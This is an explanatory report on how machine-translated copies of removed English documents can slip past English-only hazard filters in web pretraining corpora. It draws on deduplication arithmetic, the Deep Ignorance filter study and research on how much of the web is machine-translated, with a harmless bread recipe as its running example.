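# Machine-translated copies of removed English documents in web training corpora

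## How a translated copy can outlive the English original

Developers train large language models on text from the web, far more of it than anyone could read. A small part of that text could help someone cause serious harm, and some developers now remove it before training. They use a hazard filter, which can be a word list, a classifier (a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to some category), or both in sequence. An English-only filter is one built and tested on English and applied only to English text.

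The web often holds the same document in several languages. A translated copy is a machine translation of a specific English document. Such copies appear on mirror sites, content farms and publishers' own foreign-language pages. If the filter removes the English original but leaves the copy, the developer has removed less content than it believes.

How often this happens with hazardous text is an open question. No published study seems to have traced such documents from the English page to what a model learns. Existing studies measure related problems, nearly all of them on harmless text.

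### From web page to training set

Suppose a developer has decided that its model should know nothing about baking bread. A hobbyist's website has a bread recipe in English, written as a laboratory protocol with numbered steps, masses in grams and a temperature for every stage. A second site has published a machine translation of it in Spanish.

Both pages first have to enter a crawl, a bulk download of the web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes a new snapshot about once a month. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, counts about 2.19 billion pages in the April 2026 snapshot. The two bread pages enter as separate records, and nothing in the archive links them.

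Language identification comes next and separates the English pages from the translated ones. The English corpus in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) keeps a page only if a small classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65 for English, which about 40% of documents receive. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) took the other 60% and sorted it into more than a thousand languages with a second classifier, which places the Spanish protocol in the Spanish set. The cut-off for each language is the median confidence score minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

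Then the developer removes near-duplicates, documents that say almost the same thing in almost the same words. In the corpus that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, exact matching removed 66% of the documents, and a fuzzier comparison removed 24% of the remaining 12.7 billion. But Penedo and colleagues ran their comparison separately for each language, so they never compared a Spanish page with an English one.

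Text quality rules remove more pages. In FineWeb2, for instance, a page must contain at least two very common words of its language and must not be too repetitive. A fluent machine translation should pass such rules, but a garbled one may not.

Neither FineWeb nor FineWeb2 includes a hazard filter, so a developer who wants one has to add it. Our developer runs an English-only filter for bread. It catches the English protocol, but the Spanish one enters the training set with the rest of the Spanish text. Running the same filter on the Spanish text might not help much either. The English filter described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) keeps documents without further review if they contain too few words from a list, and a Spanish page contains few English words.

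### Why duplicate detection does not connect the two

Suppose the developer did compare across languages. The usual method would still fail, and the arithmetic shows how badly.

In 1997 Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, proposed comparing documents by their shingles. A shingle is a run of *n* consecutive words. The phrase "a rose is a rose is a rose" has five runs of four words, but only three different ones, because two of them occur twice. Write S(A) for the set of different shingles in document A. The similarity of two documents is then the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two together:

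$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S(A) \cap S(B)|}{|S(A) \cup S(B)|}$$

Broder called this resemblance, but it is now better known as Jaccard similarity. It ranges from 0 (no shingles in common) to 1 (the same set of shingles).

Here is one sentence of the bread protocol: "Mix 500 g of flour with 350 g of water and rest the dough at 24 °C for 30 minutes." A lightly edited English copy has "leave" in place of "rest". The Spanish copy reads: "Mezclar 500 g de harina con 350 g de agua y dejar reposar la masa a 24 °C durante 30 minutos." Counting "°C" as one word, the similarities to the original are:

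| Words per shingle | Edited English copy | Spanish translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17/19 = 0.89 | 6/31 = 0.19 |
| 2 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 3/34 = 0.09 |
| 3 | 15/21 = 0.71 | 0 |
| 5 | 11/21 = 0.52 | 0 |

The Spanish sentence shares only numbers and units with the English one. With two-word shingles, only "500 g", "350 g" and "24 °C" still match, and with three-word shingles nothing does. Longer matches across languages occur only where the software left a longer stretch of text untranslated, such as a chemical formula, a full name or a reference list.

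The values in the English column fall too, because changing one word changes every shingle that contains it, up to *n* of them. This lowers the similarity much more for a short sentence than for a whole document. If ten scattered words out of 1,000 are changed, 946 of the 996 five-word shingles stay the same, for a similarity of 946/1,046, or 0.90.

Comparing every pair of web pages is infeasible. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, Broder, Glassman and colleagues estimated that their 30 million documents would require about a quadrillion comparisons. One current Common Crawl snapshot would require over two thousand times as many.

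MinHash avoids the problem by reducing each document to a short fingerprint. A hash function gives every shingle a number that is effectively random but always the same for that shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Among all the distinct shingles in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents' minimums match exactly when the shingle with the smallest number occurs in both, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives an estimate of that similarity.

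FineWeb and FineWeb2 both use 112 hash functions on five-word shingles, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight minimums agree in at least one group. With similarity *s*, the chance of that is

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

The edited bread protocol has *s* = 0.90, and the method finds such pairs more than 99.9% of the time. It finds 77% of pairs at 0.75, the designers' target, and about 5% at 0.5. A Spanish copy that reached 0.10 because of a long English reference list would match its original about once in seven million tries.

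The obstacle is comparing documents by their words, as Broder and colleagues noticed at the time. Their method can use other features, and for documents in foreign languages they suggested labels from a "multi-lingual concordance", an index that would list *flour* and *harina* under one entry.

Multilingual embeddings can do roughly that today. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and a multilingual network is trained to give translations of the same sentence similar lists. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each sentence into 1,024 numbers. Given a sentence in one of 201 languages and a pool of English candidates, the system picks the wrong translation 0.7% of the time. The error rises to 6.1% when the pool also contains English sentences altered to be near misses. This matters for protocols,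 where two documents may differ only in a temperature. These results are for single sentences from test sets. In a search for whole documents among billions of pages, far more texts could resemble each other by chance.

### Two senses of "removed"

The bread protocol could disappear in two quite different ways, and translated copies matter differently in each.

A corpus filter deletes a document from one developer's training data, but the page stays on the web, where translation software can keep making copies that the next crawl can pick up. The developer can keep the deleted text and could in principle search the rest of the corpus for translations of it.

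When the hobbyist, the hosting company or a court takes a page down at the source, later crawls miss it, but earlier crawls still contain it. FineWeb2 draws on 96 Common Crawl snapshots from the summer of 2013 to April 2024, so a page in any language that vanished in 2018 can still be in it. Broder and colleagues proposed putting this persistence to use in a "lost and found" for dead links, which would group pages from successive sweeps of the web so that a reader could trace a document to its new address. A translated copy on someone else's server stays up until its own host deletes it, and later crawls may pick it up for the first time long after the original is gone. By then a developer may have no English text to start a search from.

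### What it would take to defeat an English-only filter

A Spanish bread protocol in the training set means that the filter has failed only if four conditions all hold.

For a translation to stay in a training corpus after the English original is removed, the translation must exist and a crawler must have reached it. General figures on how much of the web is translated text don't show whether this has happened for hazardous documents, because those documents are not a random sample of the web. A technical protocol may attract fewer translators than a celebrity profile, but it may also sit on a site that translates every page automatically.

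The copies must also pass the filter. If the developer filters only English text, Spanish pages skip this step unless language identification mistakes them for English. But some developers filter other languages too. *Apertus* (2025) describes training data filtered with toxicity classifiers for nine languages, which removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. A classifier trained only on English examples can also work in other languages if it takes multilingual embeddings as input instead of words. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used an educational-quality classifier trained only on English to select the top tenth of pages in English and 20 other languages. Language models trained on these pages clearly outperformed models trained on text without such selection.

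That result may not carry over to hazard filters, for two reasons. Sabolčec and colleagues measured quality and left other uses, such as toxicity, to future work. They also found that a classifier gave lower scores overall to languages missing from its training data, although it could still tell encyclopedia-style text from ordinary web text. Lower scores do no harm when a filter keeps the top 10% in each language, but a hazard filter with one cut-off for all languages would let more through where scores are low.

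Next, the model has to learn something from the copy that it can use in English. The quantities in the bread protocol look the same in both languages, but the order of the steps and the reasons for them have to carry over from Spanish prose. The translation may have damaged them on the way: software that renders "proof the dough" as an instruction to test it has lost a step. (A user who asks in Spanish needs no carrying over at all, so this condition is stricter than the harm requires.)

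Last, there must be enough copies to affect what the model learns. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 64 million parameters on simple English stories and Spanish versions translated by another language model, and tried to stop it from learning Spanish. Removing every Spanish story made the model predict Spanish badly, as intended, but much of that effect disappeared when even a few were left in. This suggests that small leaks can matter, but the evidence is indirect. The model was tiny, and the experiment aimed to keep out the Spanish language itself, which any Spanish story teaches. A particular fact about bread appears in far fewer documents, and the experiment did not test whether a model can state in English a fact it learned in Spanish.

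### Counting the survivors

The first two conditions and the size of the leak fit into one sum over languages:

$$\text{expected survivors} = \sum_{\ell} R \times c_\ell \times p_\ell \times m_\ell$$

*R* is the number of removed English documents. For each language ℓ, *c* is the average number of translated copies per removed document, *p* is the chance that a copy gets into the crawl, and *m* is the share of crawled copies that the filter misses.

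The numbers here are invented to illustrate the calculation, with *R* set to 10,000. An English-only filter misses everything in other languages, so *m* is 1. The last column is for a hypothetical filter that covers all three languages and misses 20% of the Spanish and German copies and 60% of the Indonesian ones.

| Language | Copies per document (*c*) | Chance of being crawled (*p*) | Survivors, English-only filter | Survivors, multilingual filter |
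|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.05 | 0.5 | 250 | 50 |
| German | 0.03 | 0.5 | 150 | 30 |
| Indonesian | 0.02 | 0.4 | 80 | 48 |
| Total | | | 480 | 128 |

In this made-up case, the English-only filter leaves about one translated copy for every 21 documents it removes. The multilingual filter cuts the number of these copies by almost three quarters, and Indonesian goes from the smallest source of remaining copies to nearly the largest.

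The copies behind this average are probably spread unevenly. A site that translates one page tends to translate them all, so one removed document may have twenty copies and the next hundred none. The calculation also leaves out later steps in the pipeline. Quality rules may drop a surviving copy, and deduplication within Spanish merges identical translations from several mirrors into one. FineWeb2 can then raise the count again, because it repeats some documents up to ten times in training based on how many duplicates each one had, favouring the duplicate counts at which its quality rules had removed the least. A Spanish protocol with a handful of mirrors could therefore be counted several times.

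A developer knows one of the four factors, *R*, from its own filter. The other three seem to be unmeasured for hazardous text in any language: how many copies such documents have, how many of those copies the crawls hold, and how many of those a given filter would miss if the developer ran it on them. The sum also leaves out how much a surviving copy affects a model's answers in English, which is also unmeasured for hazardous text.

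## An English hazard filter step by step: Deep Ignorance

The share of translated copies that a filter misses depends on how the filter works, which developers seldom publish. Deep Ignorance, an August 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, describes a biology hazard filter in enough detail to trace how it handles a page. The study was a joint project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers filtered a web corpus, trained language models from scratch on what remained, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

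Deep Ignorance tried to remove "proxy" knowledge, the fairly harmless background in virology and laboratory technique that someone would need before doing anything dangerous. The WMDP-Bio test measures this knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions, and its makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

### Foreign pages drop out before the filter runs

The corpus was a deduplicated version of DCLM, a public collection of English web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started from about 200 billion unfiltered Common Crawl documents and reused the filtering rules of RefinedWeb, an older English corpus. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), RefinedWeb selects English pages using a language classifier with a cut-off of 0.65, as FineWeb does.

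A simple word-pair classifier would then score the quality of any Spanish page that got through, and Li and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pages. The classifier's examples of good text were instruction-style answers and posts from a Reddit forum for plain explanations. These are essentially English, so a Spanish page would probably score low. DCLM also stops at the end of 2022 to avoid text generated by language models, so it contains no translations that appeared later.

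So the Spanish bread protocol would almost certainly never have reached the hazard filter. Almost no hazardous content leaks through translated copies in this experiment, and for the same reason we can't use it to estimate how large such a leak would be elsewhere.

The leak is small rather than zero because language identification makes mistakes. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier line by line over six supposedly English corpora. They estimated that 0.22% of the text in C4, a web corpus already filtered to remove other languages, was foreign. At that rate, 500 billion tokens (word pieces) of DCLM would include about 1.1 billion foreign ones, spread over every subject and language. Some of the foreign lines they checked by hand appeared next to English translations,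 which a hazard filter could still match. A wholly foreign page that the classifier mistakes for English is harder to catch.

The leak becomes serious when a developer deliberately keeps the foreign-language pages. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline with the same 0.65 cut-off, but it puts pages below the cut-off into a separate multilingual partition instead of discarding them. Suppose a developer runs a filter like that of O'Brien and colleagues over both parts and trains on what remains.

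### The word list

O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from 15,231 of the proxy papers. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted scientific keywords from each paper and then checked whether each keyword, on its own, pointed to the hazardous subject. To exclude terms common in ordinary biology, the researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances were in proxy papers. That left 6,178 terms. Pages with two or more of them go to the second stage. The rest stay in the corpus without further checks, as 91.58% of documents in the main training set did.

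The list caught 98% of the proxy material in the test documents. Once the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the flagged documents were proxy material, and this precision must be lower on the open web, where such material is far rarer. The study reports no test in other languages.

An English word list can still match some terms in a translated document, because technical vocabulary is more international than everyday vocabulary. A word list for bread might include *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, the Latin name of baker's yeast, which a Spanish translator would leave alone, and "crumb structure", which would be translated. Species names, abbreviations, product names and the titles in a reference list often stay the same in translation, so a translated scientific paper could well reach two matches. A translated news story or forum post on the same subject has fewer of these terms and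 probably would not. How much translated text an English list catches is unknown until someone measures it.

### The classifier behind the word list

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small neural network that O'Brien and colleagues trained on 198,184 documents, about a third of them proxy material. They worried that a classifier trained on scientific papers would not recognise the same knowledge in other forms, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and they added web pages that Llama 3.3 had labelled. These additions vary the genre of the training data, but they describe no similar step to vary its language.

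Deep Ignorance sets the cut-off very low, at 0.0105. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and a document is removed if any chunk scores above the cut-off. This makes the filter cautious for English, but nobody knows how it would score Spanish text. Spanish scores could be lower across the board, as they were when Sabolčec and colleagues tested quality classifiers on languages missing from the classifiers' training data. But a single English abstract at the top of a translated paper might score high enough to remove the whole document.

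The order of the stages may matter more than any of this, because the classifier only scores pages that the word list has flagged. Replacing ModernBERT with an excellent multilingual model would not help with a Spanish page that has fewer than two matches. The developer would also have to translate the word list, or drop it and run the classifier on every page.

In one version of the filter, O'Brien and colleagues kept the amount of science in the corpus steady by replacing the removed documents with pages that the word list had flagged and the classifier had then cleared. On a multilingual corpus, a Spanish copy that the classifier wrongly cleared would join the pool of replacements, and could then appear in training more often than if there had been no filter.

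### Why a filter might stay English-only

Building and running the two-stage filter took 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model, largely because the word list let more than nine in ten documents skip the classifier. A developer who had to score every foreign-language page with a neural network would lose that saving.

Processing time has limited language coverage before. *AURORA-M* (Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15-billion-parameter model trained on code and five languages: English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese and Vietnamese. In one step, the team sorted web pages by register (the kind of text, such as news or lyrics) and removed some pages of the most common kinds. They applied this step only to English because their multilingual classifiers were too slow.

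That step was meant to improve quality, not to remove hazardous text. Nakamura and colleagues ran a separate quality classifier on the other languages, except for Finnish, where it removed so much that too little text remained. Aurora-M is therefore not an example of an English-only hazard filter, but it shows how a developer might end up with one by skipping a step in languages where it runs too slowly or removes too much text.

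One alternative is to translate the classifier's training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier (not a pretraining filter) whose developers wrote harmful and harmless examples in English and had language models translate them into 46 languages. They held out 10% of the examples in well-resourced languages and up to 70% in the least-resourced ones, to measure how well the classifier handles languages it has hardly trained on. Developers could use the same method for a pretraining filter. HaloGuard's developers asked for translations that sound like a native speaker, but many translated copies on the web are clumsy, so a pretraining filter should train on some of those too.

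### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens were a final phase with extra scientific and instructional text. The word list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase, about 34.5 million, and 9.36% in the final phase. Adding the classifier reduced the final-phase share to 4.96%.

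Ordinary multiple-choice scores were a poor measure of knowledge, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, which has 1,076 questions, the model isn't shown the options together, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer separately.

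| Filter in main phase / final phase | 868 harder questions | Options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list / word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list / both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the version with separate options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On the other version they scored roughly ten points above chance, perhaps because some answers can still be guessed. Scores on the general tests, which cover school and university subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension, hardly changed. Removing a tenth of the data did so little harm that O'Brien and colleagues came to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. If that holds in other languages, a developer could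 use a crude word list in each of them without doing much harm to the model.

The fall to chance also depends on the corpus. Here the English documents were nearly the only place where a model could learn the material, so removing them was enough. In a corpus that is half Spanish, German and Indonesian, the same deletions might leave the material available in those languages.

### Would a few surviving copies matter?

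O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the finished models on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The test questions came from this same collection. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still did worse than the original unfiltered model.

This looks reassuring, because if 300 million tokens of expert-chosen English don't close the gap, scattered machine-translated pages among 550 billion tokens should have almost no effect. The word list also missed about 2% of the proxy documents in its test, so some such English documents presumably stayed in the training data, yet the models still scored near chance when the options came separately.

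But the comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning differs from pretraining. The peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) was fifteen times lower in fine-tuning than in the main phase of pretraining, so the model should learn less per step. The batches were also 128 times smaller, so the same text took far more steps. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Nobody left a known number of translated copies in the pretraining data and then tested the model in English, which would settle the matter.

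An average over 868 questions can also hide the effect of one surviving document. If that document let a model answer five more questions correctly, the model's score would rise by 0.6 points, too little to stand out from noise. But for most of the hazards a filter is meant to prevent, one complete protocol matters more than a slightly better grasp of the field.

"A few" is also an assumption. The most lenient filter that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed 0.94% of the main training set, or 3.9 million documents. If that is roughly the number of pages really on the subject, and translated copies survive at the invented rate from the bread example (480 for every 10,000 removed documents), about 185,000 translated copies would remain. At DCLM's average length, they would total some 225 million tokens, around three quarters of what the researchers used for fine-tuning. The true rate may be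 far lower, but nothing published rules this one out.

Even badly garbled copies could affect test scores, at least. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the proxy papers with false information and mixed the results into the final training phase, hoping to make the filtered models even more ignorant. Scores on the proxy test often rose instead. The researchers suspect that text that resembled real writing on the subject helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. A poor machine translation might also raise scores this way without teaching the models any usable facts.

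O'Brien and colleagues call their models tamper-resistant rather than robust, and they expect that fine-tuning on enough good data would restore the filtered knowledge.

### The dispute over narrow filtering

All this assumes that removing hazardous documents is worth doing. In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided against relying on such filtering to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the directly relevant information had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Removing more had mixed results, and making it work would probably have required cutting so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

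Kyle O'Brien, speaking personally, replied that this was useful but left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. He asked how careful the filter was, whether the tests were textbook-style or harder ones built by experts in which the model acts as an agent, and whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. He also asked whether the company had replaced the removed text with harmless text on neighbouring subjects, which in the Deep Ignorance project had prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. He agreed that simple filters would struggle to make precise cuts.

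In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and chose a small language model trained for the task. Filtering the pretraining data with this model lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the trained model's advantage over guessing.

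A small drop like this has at least two possible explanations. The model may infer the missing facts from related ones it still has, or the filter may have left enough copies in the corpus for the model to learn from. We can't distinguish between these from a test score alone. Translated copies could be among those the filter left, though nobody has shown that they contributed here.

Chen and colleagues ran into a related problem within English. When they tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, a large model given written instructions scored best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96. But when they added it as a second check on real web pages, the model trained on the filtered pages scored slightly higher on the weapons questions. They suspect that real pages differ too much from the synthetic ones. Machine-translated pages are likely to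 differ from them even more.

If Wei is right about narrow filtering, translated copies are a minor concern, because the filter wasn't holding back much to begin with. If filtering works as well as it did in the 6.9-billion-parameter models, translated copies could undo more of its effect. Web search complicates both positions, because O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models answered nearly as well as unfiltered ones when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A search tool can supply that page in any language, even if the developer removed it from the corpus.

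### What developers disclose about languages

In August 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. None had explained precisely what they removed, how, how much, or how they checked the result. Language coverage is one of many details missing from these accounts. Chen and colleagues give far more detail than most, including their cut-off, but do not say in which languages they ran or tested the filter. The Apertus developers do name the nine languages their classifiers cover, but those classifiers detect toxic language rather than hazardous technical knowledge.

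A newer case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. Moonshot calls the model its most capable open-weight model of its size, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

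A company that trains on both Chinese and English presumably has to filter in both, but Moonshot does not seem to have said which languages it covered. It is also unclear whether Moonshot removed anything from the web corpus. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report, and that the model differs from its predecessor, Kimi K3, mainly in its post-training. If Moonshot removed the material only from the post-training data, the English originals may still be in the pretraining corpus alongside any translations.

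## How much of the web is translated: a 6.4-billion-sentence study

One unmeasured factor in the size of the leak is the average number of translated copies per removed document. The largest count for web text in general is in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), by Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, mostly researchers at Amazon. They counted sentences instead of documents, which makes their figures harder to apply here.

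### Merging pairs into groups

Thompson and colleagues started from ccMatrix, a public collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs that other researchers had mined from Common Crawl by comparing multilingual embeddings. Each pair consists of sentences in two languages, with a score for how well they match. A sentence with translations in several languages appears in several pairs, so Thompson's team merged the pairs into groups of mutual translations.

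Their program goes through the pairs from highest score to lowest. Suppose the first pair is "Let the dough rest for 30 minutes" and the Spanish "Deja reposar la masa durante 30 minutos". Neither sentence is in a group yet, so the program starts one. The next pair matches the same English sentence with the Portuguese "Deixe a massa descansar por 30 minutos". The program adds the Portuguese to the English sentence's group, which now covers three languages. When the Spanish–Portuguese pair comes up later, both sentences are already in the group, so the program skips it.

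Skipping pairs probably makes some groups smaller than they should be. If the Spanish sentence had been placed in one group and the Portuguese in another, the program would also skip the pair that could have joined the two groups.

The original pairs contain 21.7 billion sentences, counting repeats. Merging reduced these to 7.9 billion unique sentences, and removing near-duplicates within each group, which differed mostly in punctuation or capitalization, left 6.4 billion in 90 languages. Each sentence counts once no matter how many pages repeat it, so these counts don't measure how much translated text a model would be trained on.

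### One English sentence in eleven

In the crawls behind ccMatrix, 9.4% of unique English sentences and 17.5% of unique French sentences had at least one translation. Thompson and colleagues could calculate this share for only 54 of the 90 languages, because nobody had reported total sentence counts for the rest.

The 9.4% is the share of English sentences that have a counterpart in another language, not the share that came out of a translation program. An English original with a Spanish copy counts towards it, and so does an English translation of a Spanish original, because the data don't record which came first. The first case matters more to a developer worried about surviving copies. If most of these English sentences are originals, about one in eleven has a counterpart in another language that a crawler has already reached.

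That still doesn't give a rate for documents. "Preheat the oven to 220 °C" appears in many unrelated recipes, so finding an exact Spanish equivalent somewhere on the web doesn't indicate that anyone translated a particular one. The matching also misses real translations, especially in smaller languages. Thompson and colleagues would have preferred to use whole documents, but no suitable public collection existed.

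A year later, *DocHPLT* (Dayyán O'Brien, Malik and colleagues, 2025) provided a partial substitute by matching whole web pages in English with pages in 50 other languages. It found 124 million pairs, involving 47.5 million English documents. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) counts about 4.4 billion English documents in the corpus that was searched, so only about 1% of them had a match in another language.

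The true share of English documents with a matched partner must be higher than 9.4%, because Japanese is the largest of the 50 languages, which suggests that Spanish, French and German are missing. But a matched pair has only about 15 sentence alignments, while the documents average 49 sentences. Some pairs may match by accident because they share stock phrases, and a page that aligns with its partner sentence for sentence may well be a machine translation. The share of English documents with a complete translated copy could therefore be far below 9.4%, but neither study settles this.

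### A few groups hold many of the copies

Thompson and colleagues call a sentence multi-way parallel if it exists in three or more languages. Only 37.5% of their groups are that large, but those groups contain 57.1% of the sentences. Several other things change with the size of the group:

| Languages in group | Groups (millions) | Sentences (millions) | Estimated translation quality | Average length in English (characters) | "Conversation and opinion" |
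|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,368 | 2,736 | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 573 | 1,895 | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 177 | 1,004 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 70 | 745 | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

If every group consists of one original and its copies, groups with eight or more languages make up 3.2% of all groups but hold 16% of the copies. Thompson and colleagues propose using multi-way parallelism to find low-quality machine translation and filter it out of training data. Such a filter would also remove some translated copies of hazardous documents, but it would miss those in two-language groups, which hold about a third of all copies.

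Sentences in smaller languages tend to belong to larger translation groups. The average sentence belongs to a group of 8.6 languages in the ten languages with the least data, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Since a large share of all sentences in smaller languages also has at least one translation, Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced a large part of all web text in those languages. Developers are also less likely to have good hazard filters for these languages.

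### Why falling quality points to machines

Because nothing in the data labels a sentence as machine-translated, the main evidence is the quality column in the table. Thompson and colleagues used CometQE, a neural network trained on human ratings, which scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence. They scored a million sentence pairs for each group size in each of eight translation directions among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. Average quality was 6.2 points lower in groups of eight or more languages than in two-language groups. It fell in every direction, including by 3.3 points from Japanese to English and 8.8 from Chinese to English, and the difference in sentence length did not explain the drop.

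The researchers took the lower average quality of larger groups as a sign that they contain more machine translation, and the costs make that plausible. A publisher has to pay human translators again for each new language, so it would seldom order eight translations of a text it cared little about. With software, the eighth language costs almost nothing. Most machine translation on the web at the time came from systems well below human quality, so more of it would lower the average.

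The merging could account for part of the fall. In a large group, the English and German sentences may both be translations of a Spanish original, or may have joined the group through different partners, and some drift between them would be normal even with good human translators. But the matching scores improve as groups grow, and they should worsen if loose matches explained the whole fall. The improvement is consistent with machine translation, because the embedding model used to calculate the scores rates machine output higher than human translations.

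There is some more direct evidence, but only from private correspondence. The developers of ParaCrawl, another collection of parallel text, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for recognising common translation plug-ins removed most of the text they had collected in smaller languages that popular translation systems support. These plug-ins let a site owner offer every page in dozens of languages without having to read the translations.

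Some of the largest groups are surely human translations. Religious sentences make up 3.4% of two-language groups and 5.4% of groups with eight or more languages, and people were translating scripture long before machine translation existed. In HPLT 3.0, a multilingual web corpus, Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 small-language collections in which more than half the documents came from biblical sites. Group size is therefore decent evidence of machine translation in a large body of text, but poor evidence for any one page.

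### Tips for new boat owners

Sentences that exist in many languages are short, as the table shows, and also easy to predict. GPT-2, an early language model, predicted English sentences from larger groups better than sentences of similar length from smaller ones.

Thompson and colleagues had professional linguists sort 10,000 random English sentences into 20 topics. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of the sentences with one translation and 40.1% of those in eight or more languages. The researchers then searched the web for 100 of the most widely translated sentences in this category. Most came from articles that needed little or no expertise to write, on subjects such as deciding to be happy, being taken seriously at work, or six tips for new boat owners.

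This is typical of content farms, sites that publish cheap articles in bulk to earn money from advertising. The English showed none of the awkwardness of translated text, so Thompson and colleagues think the articles start in English and site owners then machine-translate them into many languages to earn more from advertising. This is their only evidence on the direction of translation, and it comes from 100 sentences on one topic. They say the pattern may not hold for other topics or languages.

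The jump to 40.1% may also exaggerate the change in subject. "Conversation and opinion" was partly a category for sentences with no clear topic. The annotators' instructions put a line of fiction about a warrior there, along with a forum user's request to be left alone. Short sentences give annotators less evidence of the topic, and the most widely translated sentences are the shortest. Thompson and colleagues checked that length did not explain their results for quality and predictability, but they don't report checking this for topic.

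Yiddish web pages provide better evidence on content farms. *MameLoshnLM* (Katz, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) examined all 143,708 pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, an older multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. Only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources, and 21.9% were in Hebrew. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine translations, which the researchers identified by language codes in the web addresses. A sample of 50 suspect sites had an average of 25 language editions each, compared with fewer than one for genuine Yiddish sites.

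The suspect sites mostly offered gambling, games, pornography or content-farm articles. Today's native Yiddish speakers live mainly in Hasidic and other strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, so few of these pages can have been meant for them. The vocabulary is consistent with this, since words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 3.6% of content words on the suspect pages and 10.2% on the genuine ones. Katz and colleagues counted whole pages, the unit that a hazard filter works on, and reached much the same conclusion as Thompson and colleagues by a different method.

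### Where a laboratory protocol would fit

The bread protocol would belong under "food and drink", which makes up 1.7% of sentences in two-language groups and 0.9% in the largest groups. The topic list has no science category, so an annotator would have to file a laboratory method under health, education, industry or "other".

Technical text seems less likely to be translated. Protocols are full of rare terms and exact quantities, which make them hard to predict, and a content farm has little reason to translate a page that few people look for. A virology method is presumably less likely to exist in eight languages than an article on deciding to be happy.

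The topic figures support this guess less than they appear to. "Conversation and opinion" grows from 22.5% of sentences in two-language groups to 40.1% in the largest, so the combined share of the other categories has to shrink. If that category is left out, health-related sentences (which include beauty and fitness) rise from 8.4% to 10.7% of the remainder and computers and electronics from 4.8% to 5.8%, while food and drink falls from 2.2% to 1.5%. The smallest categories rest on a few dozen sentences, so these shifts could be noise, but they don't show practical subjects dropping out as the number of languages grows.

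A more basic gap is that the linguists classified only sentences that had a translation. Without the same breakdown for untranslated English, nobody can work out how likely a sentence on a given topic is to have a translation.

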